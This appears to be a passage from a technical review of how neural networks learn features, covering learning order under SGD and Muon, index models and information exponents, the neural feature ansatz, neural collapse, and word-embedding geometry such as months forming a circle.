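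They analyse linear regression, which has one layer and no saddles. The error along each principal direction of the data shrinks at a rate proportional to that direction's variance λᵢ. The analysis assumes more input dimensions than examples, random starting weights, random true weights and variances that fall geometrically:

λᵢ = e^(−c(i−1))

Mao and colleagues call such data sloppy. With c = 1, the first four variances are 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, so gradient descent fits the first few directions long before the rest. Training ten times longer fits only about 2.3 more directions.

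The dimension of the set of training paths depends on the slope c, the number of steps and the size of the true weights relative to the starting weights. It increases with more steps and decreases with larger true weights. The slope and the number of steps matter less when the true weights are larger.

That last effect helps explain why, in the earlier study, inputs that varied equally in all directions still gave low-dimensional paths. With such "whitened" inputs, a one-layer model that starts near zero moves in a straight line towards the answer, whatever the rank of its weight matrix W. Greedy learning is a claim about the rank of W at each moment, so low-dimensional paths through prediction space are not evidence for it.

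An experiment could separate the two explanations by using data for which they predict opposite learning orders. Suppose input direction A has variance 1 and a true weight of 0.5, while direction B has variance 0.25 and a true weight of 8, and each feeds its own output. A one-layer model learns A first because A's higher variance makes its error shrink faster. In the two-layer linear network, the initial growth rate depends on variance times true weight, which is 0.5 for A and 2 for B. If both start at strength 0.001, the half-rise times are as follows.

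| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Two layers | 6.2 | 2.2 |

Researchers could then train a deep nonlinear network on these data, starting from weights of several different scales. If it behaves like the two-layer network, it should learn B first, and smaller starting weights should lengthen the delays by calculable amounts. If variance alone sets the order, it should learn A first, and the starting scale should matter little. Whitening the inputs would be another useful check, because it should remove the order that comes from the data but not the order that comes from the layers.

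### Changing the optimiser

Muon, a recent optimiser, provides a strong test of the saddle explanation because it changes the part of gradient descent that creates the plateaus. It averages the gradient of a weight matrix over recent steps, then sets all the non-zero singular values of the result to approximately 1. The update therefore keeps the gradient's directions but moves about equally far along each. Researchers adopted Muon for its speed, and Dragutinović and colleagues report that it is already used to train large models such as DeepSeek-V4.

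They analyse a simplified version with an exact SVD and no averaging. Under the same assumptions as before, with starting weights close to zero, u and v now grow at a constant speed of 1 until their product reaches s. The strength of each mode is therefore

a(t) = min(t², s)

Under Muon, all the modes grow together, and the weakest finishes first. In the three-mode example, every mode has strength 0.25 at time 0.5, so W has three equal singular values. The modes finish at times 0.5, 1 and 2, the reverse of the usual order. There are no plateaus, because Muon scales up the tiny gradients near a saddle to full size. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues, and prove a similar contrast for a simplified attention layer, where gradient flow activates one attention head at a time and simplified Muon activates all of them together.

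So the architecture and data don't determine the order by themselves. This supports the mathematical account, which explains both behaviours, but rules out any general claim that neural networks learn their strongest directions first. It is also consistent with Xu and colleagues' report that Muon trains deep networks mostly within the subspaces they identify, since an optimiser can stay in a small subspace while learning every direction in it at once.

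### Spurious features

A spurious feature predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Dragutinović and colleagues built one into MNIST by adding a bright pixel to every image, whose position depended on the digit. A network could then get the right answer from either the digit or the pixel. To find out which it used, they tested it on images where the pixel's position corresponded to a different digit from the one shown.

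They trained a small convolutional network with Muon and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The SGD network relied on the digit for longer and still followed it more often than the pixel at the end of training. The Muon network began using the pixel earlier and followed it more often by the end. Both networks contained information about both features, but they differed in how much weight they gave to each.

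Making the pixel brighter reversed the advantage. SGD favoured the pixel because it had become the stronger feature, while Muon still learned both and did better on the digit alone. Earlier studies had concluded that simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions first, makes SGD more vulnerable to spurious features. That seems true only when the spurious feature is dominant.

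The linear theory correctly explains the direction of this reversal, but it did not predict the brightness at which it would happen. Nobody can calculate the "strength" of a handwritten digit in this network, so the researchers assumed strengths for the two features and compared the resulting curves with the measured ones. Their comparison across brightness levels also uses the best accuracy each network reached during training on digits without the pixel. Someone with only the original training data could not tell when to stop training to get that accuracy.

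### Shared structure

A second experiment links low rank to generalisation more directly. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input sources, seven output sources and one shared hidden layer. Every source used its own code for the same four numbers, and the task was always the same mapping from numbers to outputs. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings of input and output source.

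With SGD, the network learned the mapping for all 49 pairings, and its hidden layer had approximately rank four, the dimension of the task. With simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 training pairings equally well but failed on the others, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. Greedy learning explains the difference. A direction that serves many pairings receives gradient from all of them, so under SGD it grows faster than directions that serve only one, an advantage that Muon removes.

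The evidence from transformers is weaker. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The SGD model did almost as well on these as on steps of 2, while the Muon model did poorly. But SGD also failed when they made the setup more like ordinary language-model training, by switching to cross-entropy loss or by adding layer normalisation or fully connected layers. All the experiments were small enough to run in minutes on a single processor.

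These results suggest that we cannot use the singular values of the data to predict the order in which models trained with Muon learn, even in the simplest linear case. It would be premature to conclude that large models trained with Muon generalise worse. The singular values probably don't predict the order of learning under Adam either. Adam, the long-standing default optimiser, rescales the update for each weight separately. Dragutinović and colleagues note that a common simplification of Adam follows exactly the same equations as simplified Muon in one type of linear network. In their experiments, models trained with Adam also failed to apply the counting rule to the unseen step.

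Switching on the transformer's weights gradually, one head at a time, helped Muon, although the result varied a lot with the learning rate. Changing the order of the training data did not help. If these results hold at larger scales, developers might be able to restore some of the benefits of greedy learning without returning to SGD, which is still too unstable for training large models.

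## How does a network find the few input directions that matter?

In a linear network, the input-output correlation matrix C determines which directions form. But C can be zero even when the answer depends on a single direction. Suppose an input x has 1,000 coordinates, z is a weighted sum of them, and the correct answer is y = z². An input and its negative have the same answer, so if they are equally likely, their contributions to C, the average of yx, cancel. The linear theory then predicts no learning, although a nonlinear network can learn this target.

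Whether a network can find such a hidden direction efficiently depends partly on how much its internal features change during training.

### Lazy and rich training

Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 200 ReLU neurons trained to match a three-neuron target network on two-dimensional inputs. They multiply the trained network's output by a constant α. With α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and turn towards the target network's three directions. With α = 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move. Researchers call the first regime rich and the second lazy.

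To see why the scale matters, write the output as αg(θ), and suppose that it starts near zero and has to change by 1. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the output by about α∇g·Δθ, so the weights need to move only a distance proportional to 1/α. The error in this linear approximation is proportional to α(Δθ)², which is also proportional to 1/α. When α is large, the network is therefore almost exactly linear in its weights throughout training:

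f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ are the starting weights and ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the weights. Width can have the same effect. An infinitely wide network is lazy if its last layer scales as 1/√width, the standard choice, and rich if it scales as 1/width.

Fitting the linear model is ordinary regression on the features ∇f(x; θ₀), which training cannot change. It is equivalent to using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

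K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

If the output starts at zero, the trained network's prediction for x is a weighted sum of the kernel values K(x, xᵢ) over the training inputs xᵢ. Training sets the coefficients in this sum but doesn't change the kernel, which is fixed at initialisation. In a wide fully connected network with random initial weights, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so it treats all input directions alike.

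A counting argument shows how many examples a kernel needs. With n examples, its predictions are combinations of n functions that don't depend on the hidden direction. There are about d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree k in d inputs, so n functions can capture on average only a fraction of about n/(d^k/k!) of a target that is purely of degree k. With 1,000 inputs, the kernel therefore needs roughly 500,000 examples for a quadratic target and 167 million for a cubic one. A rich network can instead turn its weights towards the hidden direction, which is one reason linearised models often overestimate how many examples real networks need.

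### Index models and the information exponent

Theorists study this process with index models. In a single-index model, the target is y = h(z), possibly with noise, where z = θ*·x is the input's component along one hidden direction θ*. In a multi-index model, the target depends on a few such components. The inputs usually come from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, so only the target has low-dimensional structure.

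*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses the simplest case, in which a single neuron already has the right function h and has to learn only the direction θ*. The neuron trains on each example once, which is called online gradient descent. Its progress is the overlap m = w·θ*, where w is its weight vector scaled to length 1. With d inputs, a random start gives an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for 1,000 inputs.

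The expected loss depends only on m. The information exponent k is the degree of the first non-constant term in the expansion of this loss around m = 0. It is also the lowest degree above zero that appears when h is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. For example, k is 1 for z, ReLU and the sigmoid, 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z. For z³, k is 1 because z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z.

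Near the start, each step increases m by about ηm^(k−1)/d, where η sets the step size. If k is 1, the increase is constant. If k is 2, m grows exponentially, like a mode in a two-layer linear network. If k is 3, the increase is proportional to m², which is only about 0.001 at the start, so m takes about d^1.5/η steps to become large.

Random errors make the case k = 3 even harder. After T steps, they add up to about η√T/d, which exceeds the initial overlap unless η is below about √(d/T). Combining this limit on η with T = d^1.5/η gives T = d².

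Ben Arous and colleagues prove that online gradient descent needs about d examples when k is 1, d log d when k is 2, and d^(k−1) when k is 3 or more. These thresholds are sharp up to logarithmic factors, although the lower limit for k of 3 or more assumes a small enough step size. For 1,000 inputs, ignoring constant factors, the thresholds compare with the kernel as follows.

| Target | Information exponent | Online gradient descent | Fixed kernel |
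|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z² | 2 | 6,900 | 500,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1,000,000 | 167,000,000 |
| z³ | 1 | 1,000 | 167,000,000 |

The target z³ shows the advantage of adapting most clearly. Its linear part, 3z, accounts for 60 per cent of its variance, and a kernel can learn that part from a few thousand examples. The other 40 per cent is cubic, and the kernel needs over a hundred million examples to learn it. The neuron uses the linear part to find the direction, and once it has the direction it learns the cubic part too.

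When k is 2 or more, the neuron needs almost all the examples to reach a noticeable overlap, and only about d more to finish learning the direction. In simulations with 3,000 inputs, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. When they started from an overlap of 0.5, the neuron converged quickly for both targets. A loss curve can therefore stay flat for most of training even when the target is simple.

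The exponent also depends on the network. If a neuron with a linear output is trained to fit z² − 1, the expected loss is the same for every direction, so its weights move at random. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore differ in whether they find the hidden direction.

### Staircases and repeated data

A multi-index target can contain directions that a network can detect only after it has learned others. Take y = z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are components along two perpendicular hidden directions. The average of yx points along the first direction only. Once the network has learned z₁, its gradient can include z₁ as a factor, and the average of z₁yx points along the second direction.

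Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz called this pattern a merged staircase in 2022. The network learns directions one after another, as in greedy low-rank learning, but strength does not set the order. Even if the z₁z₂ term were stronger, the second direction would still be absent from the average of yx. The target y = z₁z₂ has no single-direction term to learn first, so a network has to find both directions together.

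Reusing examples can also reveal these directions. In online gradient descent, the useful part of the early gradient is y times a function of x. A step on one example moves the weights by an amount proportional to yx. If the same example is used again, the neuron's input w·x has shifted by an amount proportional to y, so the new gradient contains y multiplied by a nonlinear function of y. Gradient descent can then use nonlinear functions of the answer y, such as y³.

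For y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, so the answers have no linear correlation with the hidden component. But the average of y³z is 324, so cubing the answers lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the answers can achieve. For y = z², it is still 2, because no transformation of y can reveal the sign of z.

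Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, credit Dandi and colleagues (2024) with proving that two-layer networks trained on reused batches need only a number of examples proportional to d when the generative exponent is 1. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) gives the same result, up to logarithmic factors, for most targets with exponent 2. Common targets have a generative exponent of at most 2, so the million examples in the table result from using each example once rather than from a property of the target.

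### One large gradient step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional asymptotics of feature learning*, studied what a network learns in a single gradient step. The first layer starts as a random matrix W₀ with a row for each neuron. If the output is small at first, the main effect of the step is

W₁ ≈ W₀ + s·avᵀ

where v is the direction of the average of yx, a is the direction of the vector of second-layer weights, and s is a strength proportional to the learning rate. The added matrix has rank one, because every neuron moves along v, by an amount that depends on its second-layer weight. We can ask whether this "spike" stands out from the noise in W₀.

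Random matrix theory explains why the step has to be large. If there are as many neurons as inputs and the entries of W₀ have variance 1/d, then for large d the singular values of W₀ fill the range from 0 to 2. When the step is small enough that s is below 1, the largest singular value of W₁ stays at 2, and its input direction has almost no overlap with v. When s is 2, one singular value separates from the rest and equals 2.5, and the squared cosine between its input direction and v is 0.75. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché identified this kind of transition for a related class of matrices in 2005.

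A separated spike shows that the weights have moved along v, but v is only an estimate of the hidden direction. For y = z, the cosine between the two is about 1/√(1 + d/n), which is 0.71 with as many examples as input dimensions and 0.30 with a tenth as many. When examples are scarce, a high learning rate can therefore produce a clear spike that points mostly in the wrong direction. Researchers who find an outlying singular value in a trained network still need to check what its singular vector responds to.

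### Directions hidden from the gradient

For y = z², the average of yx is only noise, so a spike from the first step is useless. Montanari and Wang explain how gradient descent can still succeed. They train the first layer of a two-layer network using the whole dataset at every step, with the number of examples proportional to the input dimension.

Some hidden directions are easy to learn and others are hard. Gradient descent learns the easy ones within a fixed number of steps, however large the input dimension d is, but makes no progress on the hard ones in that time. For example, if y is a typical symmetric function of z₁ and z₂, the sum of the two directions is easy to learn and the difference is hard.

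After this first phase the gradient is small, and the curvature of the loss determines what happens next. For a single neuron, the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

where gᵢ depends on the example's answer and the neuron's current output. If gᵢ were independent of everything but the answer, the expected curvature would be the average of gz² along the hidden direction and the average of g along any other. The hidden direction can therefore stand out as an isolated eigenvalue. If this eigenvalue is negative, the loss curves downwards along that direction, and gradient descent can follow it. With too few examples, the noise hides the eigenvalue, by the same kind of transition as for the spike.

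Montanari and Wang calculate a threshold of about 6.0 examples per input dimension for z² and a single neuron with the GELU activation function. For a different activation function, which is roughly quadratic near zero, the threshold is 3.6. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs and 60 runs per setting, the network's success rate at finding its hidden direction jumped from near zero to near one around these values. They tuned the learning rates for accuracy, but the thresholds are predictions computed from the set-up rather than fitted to the success rates.

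The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per dimension, or 500 for 1,000 inputs, compared with the GELU neuron's 6,000. That algorithm weights the examples with an ideal function of y, whereas the neuron's loss and activation function determine its weighting. Early in training, the calculated GELU threshold rises from 4.35 at the random start to 5.85 after ten steps, as the neuron begins to fit noise.

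The theory also predicts a delay that resembles grokking. With 5,000 inputs, the neuron never found the direction at 5 examples per dimension. It found the direction after about 300 steps at 10 examples per dimension, and after about 100 steps at 15. Until then, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed high. At 50 examples per dimension, the training and test losses hardly differed. This delay is milder than usual grokking because the neuron had not completely fitted the training data before the test loss improved.

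Montanari and Wang prove only the part of the result that concerns the Hessian after any fixed number of steps. They support the link between the Hessian's isolated eigenvalue and later learning with a heuristic argument and the simulations.

### The neural feature ansatz

Index models start from a known target. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, instead propose a rule for any fully connected network. It uses the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix that records which changes to the input affect the output most:

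AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here the gradient is with respect to the input, not the weights. The neural feature ansatz is that, after training, W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to this matrix, where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix. The same should hold for later layers if we treat each layer's input as x.

Suppose the network has learned f(x) = z², with two inputs and hidden direction θ* = (0.6, 0.8). The gradient is 2zθ*, so the AGOP is the average of 4z² times θ*θ*ᵀ. If z has variance 1, this is

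| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.44 | 1.92 |
| x₂ | 1.92 | 2.56 |

The AGOP has eigenvalue 4 along θ* and 0 in every orthogonal direction. It therefore identifies θ* even though the average of yx is zero, but only because f is already a good predictor.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues turn this circularity into an algorithm, the recursive feature machine. It fits a predictor using a kernel that measures the distance between two inputs as √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)), where M starts as the identity matrix. It then computes the AGOP of the fitted predictor, uses that as the new M, and repeats. The kernel therefore changes from round to round, giving more weight to directions that affect the predictions.

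The researchers tested the ansatz on 121 tabular classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted each layer's starting weights before comparing the matrices. Both steps reduce the influence of the random start.

They then used the AGOP to find out what a network relied on. One network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.8 per cent accuracy, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 per cent when they gave every test face the same person's lips, but by 27.2 per cent when they replaced the eyes instead, so the network did depend on the directions the AGOP highlighted.

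Part of the match follows from the chain rule. If f(x) = g(W₁x), then ∇f = W₁ᵀ∇g, so the AGOP can never contain a direction that W₁ ignores. The ansatz's nontrivial claim is about the directions' relative strengths, and this claim can fail. In the two-layer linear network with balanced weights, modes of strength 4 and 1 give W₁ᵀW₁ eigenvalues of 4 and 1, but the AGOP (summed over outputs) has eigenvalues of 16 and 1. With two inputs, the correlation between these matrices is still 0.98. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that the directions match, but weak evidence that the matrices are proportional.

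Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the ansatz only in special cases, such as training on a single example or taking a single gradient step with the first layer initialised at zero. Their result for deep ReLU networks averages over random later layers and relies on a simplifying assumption about gradients. Simon and colleagues describe the ansatz as heuristic and inexact, with only partial explanations so far.

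The ansatz alone can't be used to predict anything before training, since both sides of the formula require the trained network. Recursive feature machines come closer to prediction, because researchers can run them on the data before training the network. On 12 face-classification tasks, the main direction they found had a correlation above 0.99 with the main direction of the trained network's first layer.

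Better features do not necessarily improve accuracy much, however. On the 121 tabular tasks, recursive feature machines averaged 85.4 per cent, while the same kind of kernel without feature learning averaged 83.8 per cent. Neural networks averaged 79.4 per cent.

### Inputs with structure of their own

Most of the exact results on index models concern shallow networks, Gaussian inputs and a target the theorist chose. Nobody can compute the information exponent of a task like recognising cats, because nobody can write down h or list the hidden directions. High exponents may also depend on symmetries that real data lack. For example, if z has mean 0.5 instead of 0, y = z² correlates with the centred hidden component, and its exponent drops from 2 to 1.

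Ba and colleagues' one-step analysis assumed that the inputs had equal variance in every direction. Their 2023 follow-up study gave the Gaussian inputs extra variance along one direction. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) summarises this work as showing that learning needs far fewer examples when that direction is aligned with the target.

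Cornacchia and Massoulié consider inputs made of many noisy copies of a few hidden bits, each 1 or −1. Each bit controls its own cluster of input features, and the correct output can be any function of the bits. They prove that the number of examples a two-layer network needs grows at most as a power of log d. The theorem assumes a fixed number of bits, a strong enough signal in every cluster, and a polynomial activation function of high degree. They train the first layer for only one step before training the second, and the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of bits.

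In their experiments, they dropped some of these assumptions and trained both layers of a ReLU network together. The network had to predict the product of three hidden bits, and each input feature was a copy of one bit with a 20 per cent chance of having the wrong sign. Once there were enough features, adding more did not increase the number of examples needed. This is because the extra features were more copies of the same bits, whereas extra dimensions in isotropic Gaussian inputs only add noise. With 100 features per bit, a majority vote among them would almost never be wrong.

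A similar pattern appeared in measurements of gene activity from about 12,000 blood cells. A small network learned to tell three groups of cell types apart, and for a given number of training cells, its accuracy was almost the same with 200 genes as with any larger number.

But these tasks may be easy enough to learn without the rich regime. Three bits give only eight kinds of input, and with many features, inputs of the same kind are closer to one another than to the rest, so a fixed kernel could probably learn this task from few examples too. The three groups of blood cells were also well separated before training. Cornacchia and Massoulié show that a shallow network can exploit such structure, but not that it has to change its features to do so. Training a fixed kernel on the same data would be a simple way to check whether it does. A harder test would make the answer depend on a direction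 in which the inputs vary little, since a fixed kernel should then need many more examples than a network that can adapt its features.

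## How do the loss and the data shape the final representation?

Index models explain how a network's first layer can find a few useful input directions. The structure of the final representation, next to the loss, can be much easier to predict. Image classifiers trained for long enough arrange their classes in the same geometric pattern whether the images show digits, clothes or animals. In language models the data matter more, because a word's representation depends on which other words tend to appear near it.

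### Neural collapse

The last layer of a classifier multiplies a feature vector h by a matrix W, with one row per class, to give each class a score. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the network's probability for the correct class. This loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the probabilities of the correct classes can still move closer to 1.

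Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late stage. They trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets, with equal numbers of images in each class, and observed four changes:

- The features of all the training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as they can be.
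- Each row of W approaches the direction of its class mean.
- The network's choice approaches a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest mean.

The angle follows from the symmetry. Suppose there are C vectors of length 1 that sum to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c, which must be zero, so

c = −1/(C − 1)

With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −0.5, and the means form an equilateral triangle. With ten, the cosine is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees, and with a thousand the means are almost perpendicular. The means of C classes vary equally in C − 1 directions, so their participation ratio is C − 1. A network with ten classes and 512 features per image would end with a participation ratio of 9 on its training set.

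Full collapse is a limit that real networks only approach. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that its signs appear before the training error reaches zero and strengthen gradually afterwards.

### A proof that leaves out the images

The standard explanation, the unconstrained-features model, ignores every layer before the last and treats each training image's feature vector as a free variable. It optimises these vectors and W together to minimise the cross-entropy plus a penalty on their squared entries. Mixon, Parshall and Pi introduced the model in 2020, and other theorists soon proved that its minima have the collapsed form.

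If two images of the same class have different features, replacing both sets of features with their midpoint lowers the penalty. It can't raise the images' combined cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the features. At the minimum, all the images in a class must therefore have the same features.

That leaves one feature vector per class. If these are the columns of a matrix H, the scores are Z = WH. Many pairs of W and H give the same Z, and the cheapest pair has a penalty proportional to the sum of Z's singular values. This penalty and the cross-entropy are both convex in Z, and neither changes if we renumber the classes. Averaging Z over every possible numbering therefore can't make the total worse, and the averaged matrix has one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else. Adding the same constant to all of an image's scores changes no probability, and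 the cheapest constant makes them sum to zero. The best Z is therefore

Z = a(I − J/C)

where I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and a is a number that depends on the strength of the penalty. The cheapest W and H share Z equally between them, so the inner products between class features are proportional to the same matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1 − 1/C and its other entries are −1/C. The ratio between them is −1/(C − 1), which is the cosine that Papyan and colleagues measured.

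We can make this prediction before training, knowing only the number of classes, C. It holds as long as the feature vectors have at least C − 1 dimensions and the penalty is weak enough that a > 0.

The main weakness of the argument is that it does not involve the images. A network that can fit randomly shuffled labels should collapse to the same pattern as one trained on the correct labels, although only the second has learned anything useful. The pattern also places cats as far from dogs as from lorries, so any information about how cats resemble dogs must be in the variation that remains before collapse is complete, or in earlier layers. The weak link between collapse and test error is therefore unsurprising. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data goes with worse test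 performance.

The argument also assumes that every class has the same number of images, because the renumbering step fails otherwise, and that the penalty applies directly to the features. In a real network, weight decay acts only on the weights that produce the features.

### Lower rank than collapse

Real networks have several layers of weights after any given set of features. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) analysed a deeper version of the model, in which free features pass through a stack of ReLU layers. They proved that collapse throughout the stack is not optimal once a network has enough layers and classes, because solutions of even lower rank achieve a smaller total of loss and weight decay. Collapse had looked optimal with only two layers or only two classes.

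This happens because the weight decay penalty depends on depth. If L layers together carry a signal of strength s along one direction, the sum of squared weights is smallest when each layer has strength s^(1/L), which gives a total of L·s^(2/L). Suppose one solution needs nine directions of strength 1, and another needs only four, each of strength 10.

| | Two layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine directions of strength 1 | 18 | 90 |
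| Four directions of strength 10 | 80 | 63 |

In a shallow network, the stronger signals that a low-rank solution needs add too much to the loss. In a deep network they add little, and the loss depends mainly on the number of directions, so the low-rank solution has the lower loss. ReLU makes this solution possible because it can turn low-rank inputs into the higher-rank outputs that the network needs to separate all the classes.

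In the solutions that Súkeník and colleagues construct, each class still maps to a single point, but the points are no longer evenly spaced. In their experiments, gradient descent also found lower-rank structure, both in the simplified model and on real data. The simple proof therefore works partly because its model is shallow. A theory of deep classifiers has to explain why networks often show the evenly spaced pattern even though it doesn't always minimise the loss. The explanation may depend on the path training takes as well as on where the minimum lies.

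### Alignment between features, gradients and weights

The Canonical Representation Hypothesis, which Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, extends the link between features and weights to most hidden layers. Take a layer with weight matrix W and input h, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The hypothesis is that three matrices become proportional to one another during training:

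average of hhᵀ ∝ average of ggᵀ ∝ WᵀW

The same should hold for the layer's output, with WWᵀ in place of WᵀW. The input and output each give three pairwise relations, so there are six in all.

Neural collapse satisfies the relation between features and weights. If the columns of M are the centred class means, the average of hhᵀ over the centred features is proportional to MMᵀ. The rows of W point along the means, so WᵀW is proportional to MMᵀ too. The neural feature ansatz closely resembles the relation between gradients and weights, but it uses the gradient of the network's output rather than of the loss.

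Ziyin and colleagues attribute the alignment to a balance between noise and weight decay. The random batches in SGD add noise to the weights, mostly in directions where the gradients are large, while weight decay shrinks the weights by the same proportion in every direction. When the two effects balance, the weights are largest in the directions where the gradients vary most. This explanation predicts that the alignment should weaken without weight decay or with too little gradient noise.

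When proportionality fails, the researchers propose that the matrices are related by power laws. In the two-layer linear network, for example, the eigenvalues of the AGOP are the squares of those of WᵀW. But allowing any power makes the hypothesis harder to refute, unless a theory gives the exponent in advance. Like the ansatz, the alignment relates quantities that can be computed only from a trained network, and it does not identify the directions they will share.

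### Tokens as classes

A language model is also a classifier, with tokens as its classes, but it doesn't meet most of the conditions for collapse. It has far more classes than feature dimensions, some tokens are thousands of times as common as others, and the same context can have many correct continuations. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured collapse in language models and found that larger models came closer to it but did not fully reach it.

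Suppose that "blue" follows a certain context 60 per cent of the time, "clear" follows it 20 per cent of the time, and "of" never does. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score for "blue" exceeds the score for "clear" by ln 3, or about 1.1. The best difference between "blue" and "of" is infinite, because any finite difference gives "of" some probability. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarises two related results from 2024. When the context vectors are fixed, gradient descent on a linear model fits the finite differences, while the weights keep growing along a direction that separates possible from impossible tokens. When the context vectors are also trained, a low-rank part of the scores comes to dominate, and it depends only on which tokens can follow each context.

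Like neural collapse, this limit does not depend on the exact frequencies. Real language models are unlikely to get close to it. Most long contexts occur only once in the training text, so the model has to make similar predictions in similar contexts. A model with free context vectors would not do this.

The earlier stages of training depend on frequencies. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies the same kind of model with squared loss and finds that it learns the components of the matrix of contexts and next tokens greedily. With a different weighting of the loss, all the components appear together. The same data can therefore produce different learning orders under two versions of squared loss, as they can under SGD and Muon.

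### Word embeddings from co-occurrence counts

Word2vec, a method from 2013, assigns each word a vector by using only the words that appear near it. Training raises the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ for pairs that occur close together in text and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. Writing x for wᵢ·wⱼ, a pair's contribution to the loss is

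−Pᵢⱼ log σ(x) − PᵢPⱼ log σ(−x)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If each inner product could vary independently, its best value would be log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), the pointwise mutual information (PMI). But the vectors usually have a few hundred dimensions and the vocabulary many thousands of words, so the inner products can't all take their best values.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) made the training solvable by replacing log σ(x) with the first terms of its Taylor series, −log 2 + x/2 − x²/8. Apart from a constant, the loss for a pair is then

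(1/8)(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)(x − Mᵢⱼ)²

where Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ). If two words occur together four times as often as chance, M is 1.2 and the PMI is 1.39. If they occur together exactly as often as chance, both are zero. For words that never meet, M is −2, while the PMI is minus infinity.

When every pair is weighted equally, training has to make the inner products match M as closely as the dimension allows. This is the matrix problem that produced greedy low-rank learning, with the eigenvalues of M in place of the singular values of C. The embeddings therefore gain one direction at a time until all their dimensions are used. After training, each principal component of the embeddings is an eigenvector of M, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Karkada, Simon and colleagues found that this simplified model behaves much like the original word2vec.

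In this setting, a theorist can use word counts to predict the directions and their order before training. Few other results cover natural data so completely, although the model has no hidden layers and does not use word order.

### Why the months form a circle

Several studies have found that language models represent the months as points around a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shape follows from a symmetry in the text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February occur together about as often as June and July.

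Take a simplified M with a row and a column for each month, in which each month has value 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the rest. Each row is the previous row shifted by one place, and December wraps round to January. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. For example, let the entry for month j be cos(30°·j), a wave that completes one cycle per year. Multiplying by M gives

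cos(30°·j) + ½cos(30°·(j − 1)) + ½cos(30°·(j + 1)) = (1 + cos 30°)·cos(30°·j)

so this wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.87. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. The full set is as follows.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

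The eigenvector with no cycles has the same value for every month, so subtracting the average removes it. The top two principal components are then the sine and cosine with one cycle per year, and month j has coordinates proportional to cos(30°·j) and sin(30°·j). Plotting these coordinates arranges the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

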